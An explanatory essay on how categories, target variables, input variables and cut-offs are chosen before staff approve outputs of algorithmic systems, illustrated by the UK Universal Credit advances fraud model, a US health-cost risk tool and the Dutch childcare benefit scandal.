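# Who sets the categories, variables and cut-offs when a person only approves an AI system's output

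## What is decided before a person signs off

Many organisations let software sort people into categories and then ask a member of staff to confirm the result. Benefit offices use such systems to look for fraud, job centres to ration help with finding work, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and employers to shortlist applicants. The software produces a score, label or recommendation, which takes effect once somebody approves it. The person who gives this formal approval is the approver, and the approval counts as a sign-off whether or not they examined the case.

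Before a person signs off on an AI system's output, other people have decided what the system predicts, which categories it uses, which facts about a person it considers, how much weight each fact gets and where the cut-offs lie (the scores at which a person moves from one category to another). These design choices apply to everyone who passes through the system, and the approver has usually played no part in them. People who trust human review point out that a competent official with the power to refuse can stop a bad output before it hurts anybody. Critics reply that the signature draws attention to the approver and away from those who drew up the categories. Both can be right about the same system, as an ordinary British benefit illustrates.

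### A request for an advance

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants who cannot cover their bills before the first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024/25. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Peter Schofield, 2025), a letter to Parliament from the department's then top civil servant, cites auditors' figures of around 100,000 fraudulent advance claims over eighteen months.

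The department uses a machine-learning model, among other fraud checks, to score requests before payment. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, says it scores almost a million requests a year. DWP's official description, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, gives the procedure. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. If the score is above a threshold, as the barristers' magazine Counsel explains, a member of staff looks at the available information and approves or declines the request. The rest are normally paid the same day, unless another fraud check picks them up.

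When a sixty-year-old claimant's request is above the threshold, the official who opens it works under better conditions than many approvers do. The file carries no risk score, and nothing in it shows that a model sent it. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so being in the queue is only weak evidence about a request. These precautions should reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The official can approve the request, in which case the claimant has typically lost one day.

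### What was fixed before the file arrived

A request goes to an official if *p*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *x* is the recorded characteristics of the request, *p*(*x*) is the model's estimate of the probability of fraud, and *t* is the cut-off. The model and the cut-off are already set when a claimant applies, so only *x* is new.

Somebody first decided to use the model to stop fraud before payment. They might instead have used the same data to find the claimants who needed money soonest. Before it had the model, DWP required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff checked their circumstances before paying an advance.

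The next decision is the target variable, the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. Nobody records fraud directly, so DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past advances. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) counts a referral as correct when an official went on to refuse payment. Refusal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for fraud, and an official could also refuse an honest person whose paperwork was disorganised. If DWP also used refusal to label fraud in the training data, the model learns from officials' earlier sign-offs, and today's approver is checking a prediction of what colleagues would have done.

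There are two categories, high risk and everything else, with no separate one for an honest mistake. The variables are "claim characteristics", and DWP withholds the details of the data under freedom-of-information law. A fitting procedure set the weights by finding the numbers that best reproduced past outcomes, but people chose the procedure and the data it ran on. People also chose what the official sees and what happens to each group. High-risk claims are paused and reviewed, and the rest are paid quickly.

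The cut-off largely determines who gets a human reviewer. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had one language model, GPT-4o, sort 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics under eight slightly different set-ups. All eight were about equally accurate when compared with human coders' labels, at between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to each set-up, under which a person would review any answer with a score below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% of answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another. Part of this difference probably arose because, in some set-ups, the procedure could extract the score before the model had reached its answer. Somebody also chose that procedure, and a reviewer looking at the queue could not tell what the rule had kept out of it.

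Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that authority often begins before any final decision, when need becomes a predicted cost or merit becomes a score.

### Who chooses, and what the approver can know

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out a framework for keeping records of automated decisions. It divides the people involved into managers, who commission a system and fix its specification; developers, who build it; and users, who produce decisions with it. It lists twelve steps, from procurement to disclosure, and the approver first takes part at the ninth, called use. The table compares the usual division of labour with what an official can learn from a single advance request. Actual arrangements vary a good deal.

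| Design choice | Who typically makes it | What the official handling an advance can know |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Legislature and ministers, then senior management | The general aim of preventing fraud |
| Target variable | Data scientists, on a brief from management | Nothing from the file |
| Categories | Management, or the legislature where a statute names them | That this request needs a review |
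| Variables | Data scientists or a vendor, within the records available | The facts of the claim, but not which of them counted |
| Weights | A fitting procedure that data scientists or a vendor selected | Nothing from the file |
| Cut-off | Management, often with staff numbers in mind | Nothing from the file |
| Display | Vendor or in-house designers | Only what the screen shows |
| Consequence | Legislature or management; the front-line office often sets the time per case | The two options, approve or decline |

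The analysts, programmers and managers in the middle column are system-level bureaucrats because their design settles cases that front-line officials once judged. When an organisation buys its system, these choices are split between a provider, which builds or sells the system, and a deployer, which uses it on people. The deployer's own managers may know little about the weights. DWP is both provider and deployer here, with no outside company involved. It names the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the senior owner, whereas many systems have no identifiable person at the top.

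Some errors appear only when thousands of cases are compared. DWP made this comparison for the year to March 2025. The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, but once referred, the older claimants were only 0.58 times as likely to be refused. By the department's own measure, the model was referring older claimants more often and less accurately. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, and about as likely to be refused afterwards. An official who reviews a 60-year-old's request, finds it in order and approves it cannot see these patterns from that one case.

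DWP concluded that the model needed retraining but that it was reasonable to keep using it in the meantime. In the department's favour, a one-day delay is a modest harm. The harm is more serious for a claimant whom an official wrongly refuses, and who might never have been reviewed if not for how the model treats her age group.

### Why anyone asks for a signature

Law and policy rely heavily on the person who signs off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard every regime depends on, and Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that it is becoming the default answer in American public-sector policy. People are put in the loop for different reasons, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish the roles they might fill.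 In a corrective role, a person catches errors and bias and adjusts for unusual situations. In a resilience role, they act as a backstop when the system fails. A justificatory role concerns the reasons people receive, a dignitary role concerns the respect they are owed, and an accountability role provides someone to answer for the decision.

The most familiar reason for involving a person is to correct errors, but the reason based on dignity is older than computers. A writer on the legal review site Jotwell argues that people facing prison or the loss of benefits are owed a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what those things are like. The writer cites *Morgan v. United States*, an American case holding that the one who hears must be the one who decides. Cobbe and colleagues describe a related rule in English administrative law, under which an official whom the law names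 as decision-maker may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else.

Having someone who answers can refer to at least three relationships. Responsibility means being open to blame for an outcome. Accountability means having to explain it to someone who can impose consequences. Cobbe and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's model, in which an actor gives an account to a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. Liability means being legally required to pay or face punishment. If the official carelessly misreads the claimant's bank statement and refuses her claim, the official is responsible for that mistake. Schofield, who wrote to a parliamentary committee about the model, was accountable for it, though he had presumably never seen her file. If a court awarded her damages against the department, the department would be liable, whoever was to blame.

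These aims can conflict, sometimes within one design feature. Hiding the score from the official makes sense if the aim is an independent check on the claim. But an official who does not know that a model flagged the claim cannot tell the claimant why it was held back, or report that the model keeps flagging claims from sixty-year-olds that have nothing wrong with them. Claimants can appeal against the payment decision in the ordinary way, but DWP has no separate process for challenging the model.

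A change that improves accuracy can also reduce claimants' dignity. Under the old process, every claimant had an appointment with a person. With the model, most people no longer need one, and DWP says it is around three times as effective as a random control group at identifying fraud risk. A person reads the requests the model flags, a random sample of those it rates low risk, and any picked up by other fraud checks. Many claimants surely prefer quick money to a hearing, but having someone read their file does not give them a chance to plead their case to that person.

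Naming someone responsible for a decision is the easiest of the aims to meet on paper, because someone always clicked to approve it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against making supervising staff scapegoats for problems caused by design, workload or procedure.

### When the reviewer is only nominally in charge

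Oversight is nominal when a person formally approves outputs but lacks the time, information, authority or skill to change them. In law and policy, the opposite is called meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone able and authorised to reach a different result. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements as a working test of an effective overseer: causal power (the overseer can change what happens), epistemic access (the overseer can understand the system and the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions (the overseer really wants to do the job).

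The advances official has causal power over the payment and access to the facts of the claim, and nothing suggests that the official lacks the will. DWP's evidence that staff both refuse and approve requests is some reason to think the review is genuine. It is harder to say how often they approve a flagged request. That figure would be the override rate, the share of outputs that approvers change or reject. Schofield said staff rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, for a direct saving of under £5 million, but DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, so the total number of referrals is not available.

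The official fails the first two requirements of the same test when it is applied to the model, because they have no power over the model and cannot see how it scored the request. They may therefore review the claim meaningfully without reviewing the model's design at all.

### One case and every case

A sign-off covers one case. The design choices cover all of them, so who approved those?

Overseeing a whole system requires different powers from overseeing single cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring tool that transcribes what applicants say and then scores their suitability, and that may make more transcription errors for some applicants than for others. The person overseeing single cases in real time can ignore the score and judge the applicant unaided, but only the people who oversee the system as a whole or its compliance with the rules can stop the scoring module.

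DWP both built and approved the advances model. In its assessment, it called the human decision on each request the "ultimate safeguard" and gave this as one reason to keep using the model. DWP thus used the review of individual cases to help justify the model's design, although reviewers are not told which of their cases the model picked.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, visited the department and saw some classified material. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA said it was satisfied that nationality is not among the model's risk factors, but that it could not publish any details. This gives some assurance, but claimants cannot check the finding themselves.

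The law also does not generally require anyone independent to approve such choices. Yorke examined 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and human review but leave important decisions about measures and acceptance thresholds to organisations. Some uses, such as certain police biometrics, need independent authorisation, but there is no universal process of that kind for ordinary classification.

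The standard reassurance is still that a person makes the final decision. "Real people always make the final call", a DWP spokesperson said of the advances model in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The department is now testing a second model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports the same promise about staff decisions, and also reports that some of the selection criteria will stay confidential.

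In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister gave none of these figures and replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The reply may well be accurate, because the advances model sends requests to an employee to check before payment.

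## Choosing what to predict and what to call it

The minister's reply depended on what counts as a referral. An office has to name its categories as well as decide who goes into them. American programmes for very sick patients are a good example, because researchers obtained the scores, costs and medical records of the same patients.

### From an aim to a named group

Health systems in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer patients with complex illnesses a team of nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so somebody has to work out which patients need them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial tool for this job, one of a class that by industry estimates scores about 200 million people a year. Getting from the aim to a list of patients takes five steps:

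1. The health system wants to enrol the patients who would gain most. This is a question about cause and effect (how would this patient do with the programme, and how without it?), and no record answers it.
2. The health system assumes that the patients with the greatest care needs would gain most, which turns the question into one of prediction.
3. No record contains "need" either, so the developer chooses next year's total medical spending as the target variable.
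4. A fitting procedure finds the pattern in last year's insurance claims that best predicts this sum. The claims include age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, and the developer left race out.
5. Two cut-offs divide the patients. At the hospital in the study, the tool automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for enrolment. Patients above the 55th percentile went to their own doctor, who was asked to consider enrolling them. No doctor received a prompt about the rest.

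The group at the top is now called "high-risk". The model estimated that its members would be expensive, but a doctor could easily take the name to mean that they are likely to become very ill. Other categories are just numbers, like the profiles that Polish job centres gave to unemployed people, or undefined terms, like "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in a review of American grants.

### Does the measure fit the name?

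Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought to computer science a vocabulary that social scientists have long had for this problem. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as need, teaching skill or the risk of reoffending. People measure it by linking it to something they can observe, and every such link is an assumption that can be wrong. For example, a researcher who uses income to measure social and economic status assumes that status is equivalent to true income, and often also that the income on record is accurate.

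Jacobs and Wallach cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the Universal Credit system miscalculated income by adding up a claimant's wages over a rolling month that began when they applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. The developers could have caught this by moving the start of the month and checking whether the measured income changed. This check tests reliability, meaning whether similar inputs give similar outputs.

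Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Aspect of validity | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | With income as the measure, a chief executive has higher status than a barista |
| Content | Does the measure cover what the name covers, and only that? | Arrests leave out crimes that lead to no arrest, and include false arrests |
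| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher with excellent reviews got a low score from a model based on pupils' test results |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it should not? | Predicted care costs were strongly related to race |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model did not use? | Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health |
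| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers have reason to believe? | Low income goes with poor health, though less so among students from wealthy families |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools began teaching to the test |

Agreement between measures is weak evidence when they share a flaw. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool built on arrests, but that agreement wouldn't show how well arrests measure crime. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) extends the framework beyond risk scores to language models used as judges in evaluations.

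### Cost in place of need

Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Judged by its own target, the tool did well. Let *R* be a patient's score and *C* the cost of their care the following year. The score is calibrated across the two groups if patients with the same score go on to have the same average cost:

E[*C* | *R*, Black] = E[*C* | *R*, white]

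This was roughly true. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But the equation fails if we replace *C* with *H*, the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 such conditions and white patients 3.8.

Black patients get less treatment than equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs a year. All of them had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and bias in dealings with doctors. Because of this spending gap, a model that predicts spending accurately will tend to rank Black patients below equally sick white patients.

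To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the group above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures, which appear in the paper's abstract, come from a simulated swap of patients, so they give no reason to expect as large a rise from a retrained model.

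The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target variable. Each row below describes the patients one model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target variable | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
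| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting health instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. But the selected patients then accounted for about a quarter less of the spending, a real loss for a programme meant to save money. As Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge, the maker's choice to predict cost was defensible on those grounds, since cutting costs was at least part of the aim.

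### Why the doctors did not catch it

The people who reviewed this tool's output had medical training, background information on each patient and the authority to enrol people or leave them out. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so the result does not depend only on the doctors' decisions, but their review clearly did little to offset the choice of target.

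The error lies in the order of the patients, so a doctor who checks one file at a time does not see it. A white patient near the top of the list has several chronic illnesses, and enrolling him is sensible. A Black patient in the middle of the list has a score that predicts her future costs about as well as anyone else's. Both scores are right for the target that the developer set. The person who should have had the white patient's place may be on another doctor's list, or below the 55th percentile.

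The usual tests of accuracy do not show whether a model's label was well chosen. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, point out that developers generally test a model on data labelled in the same way as its training data. Such a test measures only how well the model predicts that label. DWP's fairness assessment has this limitation because it uses officials' refusals as its yardstick.

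### How a team settles on a target

Passi and Barocas also watched people make such a choice. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, and did more than fifty interviews there. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

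The discussions involved this manager, a business analyst, a data scientist, and the manager and director of the data science team. The account mentions no dealer or borrower taking part. Some on the business side thought a lead's quality depended on salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead was one that a dealer could finance, and since dealers had different rules, the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to approve them.

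Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the rest had little reason to start. The team turned instead to credit scores, which it had for about 10% of leads. These scores came only as ranges, because the law barred CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent. Market research and word of mouth in the trade suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chances of approval, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

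In one range, 476 to 525, which spanned the new cut-off, the best model did only slightly better than a coin toss. The team considered buying more data from a credit bureau, but would have had to pay for it before finding out whether it helped. Two months later the company halted the project.

Each version of the target would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have repeated the dealers' existing preferences. The credit-score version might have shown dealers people they would not have considered before, while excluding everyone with scores below 500, including people some dealers might have financed. Passi and Barocas do not say which was fairer. They report that the team never explicitly discussed the ethics of the choice, and that cost, data and business needs shaped it far more.

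Later interviews suggest that the pattern in this abandoned project is common. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, between September and December 2023. ("Bricolage" means making do with whatever is at hand.) The data scientists weighed validity against four other criteria: how accurately a model could predict the target, how simple it was, what resources it needed, and whether it would work in other places.

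Of the five criteria, validity was the one participants tended to compromise on. Several had a fixed minimum for predictive accuracy, and one would drop a project whose score fell below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. None of the five is easy to satisfy with borrowed data, but validity takes judgement, whereas accuracy is measured by a single number. One participant set out to predict heart problems in people with diabetes, found this hard, and switched to kidney problems, which were closely related to the measurements already available. That project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the participant would have been stricter about a tool for patients.

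Another participant wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new university students. The team predicted each student's school grades from their test scores and took the difference:

work ethic = actual grades − grades predicted from test scores

A student whose grades were lower than predicted was labelled as having a poor work ethic. The label had some support, because the results fitted later dropout and graduation figures. But a student could also fall short of her predicted grades because she spent her evenings caring for a parent, and an adviser who saw only the label would have no reason to consider that.

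The interviews also give reasons to respect this work. One participant went through 20 to 30 rounds with vets to define diseases in animals. Another abandoned a model for coeliac disease after realising that it had learned only from patients who already looked ill to their doctors. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams keep improvising but set minimum standards for validity before they start. Their sample is small and came from their own professional networks, so it cannot show how often standards slip.

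### When a category stops looking like a choice

Some participants in these interviews copied a target that somebody had used before. A participant working on university admissions proposed predicting whether a student's average grade would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done so. Copying saves time and makes results comparable, but the reasons for the original choice can get lost.

In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems from medicine to apartheid, Bowker and Star (1999) ask who made each category and who may change it. They observe that people mostly do not notice the categories they live with until one breaks down or people fight over it. American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as an illness after gay and lesbian campaigners lobbied them. The US government decided in 1997 to let people choose more than one race on official forms, a change that multiracial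 families had marched for and many Black and Hispanic civil rights groups had opposed. Bowker and Star use the term naturalisation for what happens when nobody is disputing a category. Säljö and Hjörne summarise it as the process by which categories come to seem self-evident, even if they were once in dispute.

Cost had become a common target for health prediction tools. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Hospitals, universities and public agencies built similar models. A buyer comparing products would have found that they all predicted cost, and a doctor who later used one would have had even less reason to ask why.

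### The case for writing the measure down

A defender of these systems can fairly answer that every institution with too few places must rank people somehow. A doctor who chooses patients unaided also relies on some idea of need, but nobody can look it up, whereas an explicit target can at least be inspected and replaced. Bowker and Star accept part of this defence, since they say each category inescapably favours one point of view and silences another.

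After the researchers contacted the health tool's maker, the company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own records and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed only the model's target, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Correcting thousands of doctors' private notions of need would probably take much longer.

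Inspection requires access, though, and Obermeyer and colleagues stress that theirs was unusual because companies generally keep such tools proprietary. The maker had the records to run the same comparison, but did so only after outsiders brought it a result. An explicit target also does not settle what the programme is for. Predicting cost is reasonable if a health system mainly wants to save money, and "high-cost" would then be the accurate name, but a health system that wants to help the sickest patients needs another target. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such differences openly as differences of values, since the mathematics hides them from the people affected.

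In 2019 the researchers and the maker hoped to include the improvements in a future version of the tool. In 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in care, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. Even so, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* still described tools for finding high-needs patients in 2024 as often designed to predict future medical spending.

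## Choosing the variables

Once a team has a target, somebody must choose a few variables to predict it with, because no organisation can record everything that matters about a person. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of American employers who look for graduates of famous, expensive universities. If few members of some racial groups attend those universities, this variable puts those groups at a disadvantage.

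The choice of variables usually depends on what data is already on file, what predicts well, what the law permits and what managers ask for. All four influenced the choice in the Dutch childcare benefits system.

### The Dutch risk model

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of formal childcare for about 583,000 Dutch households. Toeslagen ("allowances"), the branch of the tax authority that runs the benefit, pays in advance, often before checking anything, and later reclaims the money from parents who did not qualify. This makes fraud easy. From 2011, political choices pushed Toeslagen towards fighting fraud, and the pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

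In 2013 Toeslagen started using a "risk classification model" to pick out applications that might contain errors. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the model in its 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It then compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and produced a score between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring applications went to staff for review each month.

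According to a December 2021 letter to parliament, published on the government site Officiële bekendmakingen, data analysts and enforcement staff used past experience to choose which indicators to give the model. The model then calculated which indicators and thresholds worked best.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Toeslagen already had this information because foreigners must live in the country lawfully to qualify for benefits. When it set up its payment system in 2010, it also loaded the details of everyone living in the Netherlands, including people who had never claimed a benefit. The population register stopped recording the second nationalities of Dutch citizens in 2014, but in January 2020 Toeslagen's system still held them for 110,000 people.

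Being a foreigner raised an applicant's score, but never enough by itself to make the score high. The model treated all foreign nationalities alike and counted people with dual nationality as Dutch. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model did not use data on dual nationality, although some press accounts suggest that it was a risk factor. The authority also found that Toeslagen kept these data unlawfully and requested them in investigations of organised fraud.

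The authority accepted that Toeslagen needed an applicant's nationality to decide whether they qualified. Using it to predict errors was unlawful, because Toeslagen could have used a less intrusive indicator that combined nationality with registration or residence status. A German registered with a Dutch town council and a Moroccan with a valid residence permit could both qualify, yet the model gave both of them a higher score than a Dutch citizen. The authority said the combined indicator would have predicted more accurately who qualified, but Toeslagen never tried it.

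A staff member checked each selected application, sometimes by phoning the parents, asking for documents or inviting them to an office. The reviewers apparently knew that the system had picked the file, but the tax authority confirmed that they did not know why. The data protection authority held that the European rule on fully automated decisions did not apply to the model's selections because staff reviewed the files.

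### When deleting a variable is not enough

Toeslagen dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped the retrained model predict errors. But according to an April 2022 letter to parliament on Officiële bekendmakingen, nationality had also entered the model through another indicator, the age of the applicant's citizen service number. Earlier letters had not explicitly discussed this. The number's age probably indicated nationality because people born in the Netherlands get a number as babies, while immigrants get one when they arrive, so an adult with a recent number has probably come from abroad.

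This is an example of redundant encoding, where other variables reveal a protected trait even after somebody removes that trait from the data. Postcodes can similarly reveal ethnic background. Zuiderveen Borgesius also cites a 2009 study that accurately predicted Facebook users' sexual orientation from their friendships.

Suppose 1,000 parents apply, of whom 200 are foreigners. Errors appear in 30% of the foreigners' applications and 10% of the citizens', perhaps because the form is only in Dutch. Within each group, people with recent numbers make errors as often as people with old ones.

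| | Recent number | Old number | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Citizens | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Applications with errors | 52 (26%) | 88 (11%) | 140 (14%) |

A model that uses only the age of the number estimates a 26% risk for recent numbers and an 11% risk for old ones. If the cut-off is 20%, it selects 160 of the 200 foreigners (80%) and 40 of the 800 citizens (5%). A model that included nationality would have selected all the foreigners and none of the citizens. Deleting nationality reduces the difference a little, but most of it remains. The age of the number predicts errors here only because it is correlated with nationality.

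Real variables are harder to judge, because many reveal a protected trait but also carry other useful information. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who warn that removing such variables often removes relevant facts too, so treating a protected group more fairly can make the model less accurate. Amnesty International calls for a ban on nationality and ethnicity data in risk scoring for crime and fraud in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Such a ban would have removed the nationality indicator, but might well have left the age of the service number in place. An office also needs some data on nationality or ethnicity to check whether its model selects one group more often.

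According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds that the model would select someone were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others in 2014, and 5.74 times as high in 2018. Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, and the nationality indicator did not raise their scores. The odds alone cannot show which indicators caused the difference.

### What the inquiries found

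A parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021 (DutchNews, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021). A parliamentary inquiry also found that algorithms played a key part in the scandal (DutchNews, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

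The data protection authority found three breaches of the law. Toeslagen had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, used nationality in the risk model, and used it to look for organised fraud. The authority called both uses of nationality discriminatory. It held the finance minister legally responsible for the data, rather than any analyst or reviewer. It later fined the tax office €2.75 million over childcare benefits and the finance ministry €3.7 million over a separate fraud blacklist, according to DutchNews (2022).

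Even the regulator had trouble finding out which variables Toeslagen used. In July 2017 the tax authority told it that nationality was not a criterion for selecting people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that the authority's statements had been wrong or incomplete. The tax authority says the nationality indicator dated from 2013, but nobody had documented the model's training before March 2016, so the regulator could confirm the indicator's use only from then on.

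It is harder to say how much of the harm came from the model. Amnesty International argues that discrimination was central to its design from the start, and the data protection authority's findings on nationality support much of that charge. But the model screened only provisional awards, and staff always decided entitlement, according to an official analysis on Officiële bekendmakingen. The direct effects of a high score were a delayed payment and, usually, a request for documents.

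Many parents suffered far more than this, because Toeslagen wrongly treated them as fraudsters and demanded thousands of euros back. The national ombudsman had already criticised its approach as disproportionately harsh in 2017, and an advisory committee later found that it had deliberately overstepped the limits of enforcement. A separate team investigated organised fraud, often through childcare agencies, and sometimes checked the model's scores for the parents involved. A study published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2024), began by acknowledging that, even after all the earlier inquiries, too little was known about how the model's selections affected people.

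Toeslagen stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. According to a November 2021 letter on Officiële bekendmakingen, its managers shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. They did not adopt the assessment of the model's privacy risks until March 2021.

### Compensation in 2026

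About 69,000 people applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000, according to the government's February announcement, *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). By that month every recognised parent had received a full assessment, but about 7,400 had lodged objections.

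Parents who lost more, such as a home or a job, can claim extra. By March 2026, around 19,000 had done so and 3,300 had received compensation, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government aims to finish by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that it would probably miss this date and that each year of delay would cost about €200 million. The budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

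There is also disagreement about who counts as a victim. The newspaper NRC reported, based on seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not really victims (NL Times, 2026, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*). In November 2026, a court in The Hague ruled that the state was liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, but the ruling does not automatically entitle other children to damages. In December, three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

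### Equally accurate models that pick different people

Several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. This is called model multiplicity, and it often arises when models use different variables. Suppose two models each classify 1,000 applications as correct or incorrect, and both are 90% accurate, so each gets 100 wrong. Whenever they disagree about an application, exactly one of them is wrong, so they disagree about 200 applications if their mistakes never overlap and none if they make the same mistakes.

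One of these models might rely on the distance to the nursery, and the other on how often a parent's reported income changes. The first will tend to select a mother who uses a nursery near her office, and the second a father who works irregular shifts. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model, so whoever chooses between them is making a policy choice about which kinds of parents will have to wait, even if that person is a data scientist who just keeps the first model to finish training.

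Toeslagen faced a choice like this in 2018. If nationality no longer improved the model's predictions, the model would do about as well without it, and whether to keep it was a question about how the state should treat foreigners. Toeslagen said nationality was removed as a result of retraining, which presumably would have kept it if it had still added a little accuracy. Toeslagen may have faced a similar choice earlier. It could not show the data protection authority that using nationality had ever been necessary.

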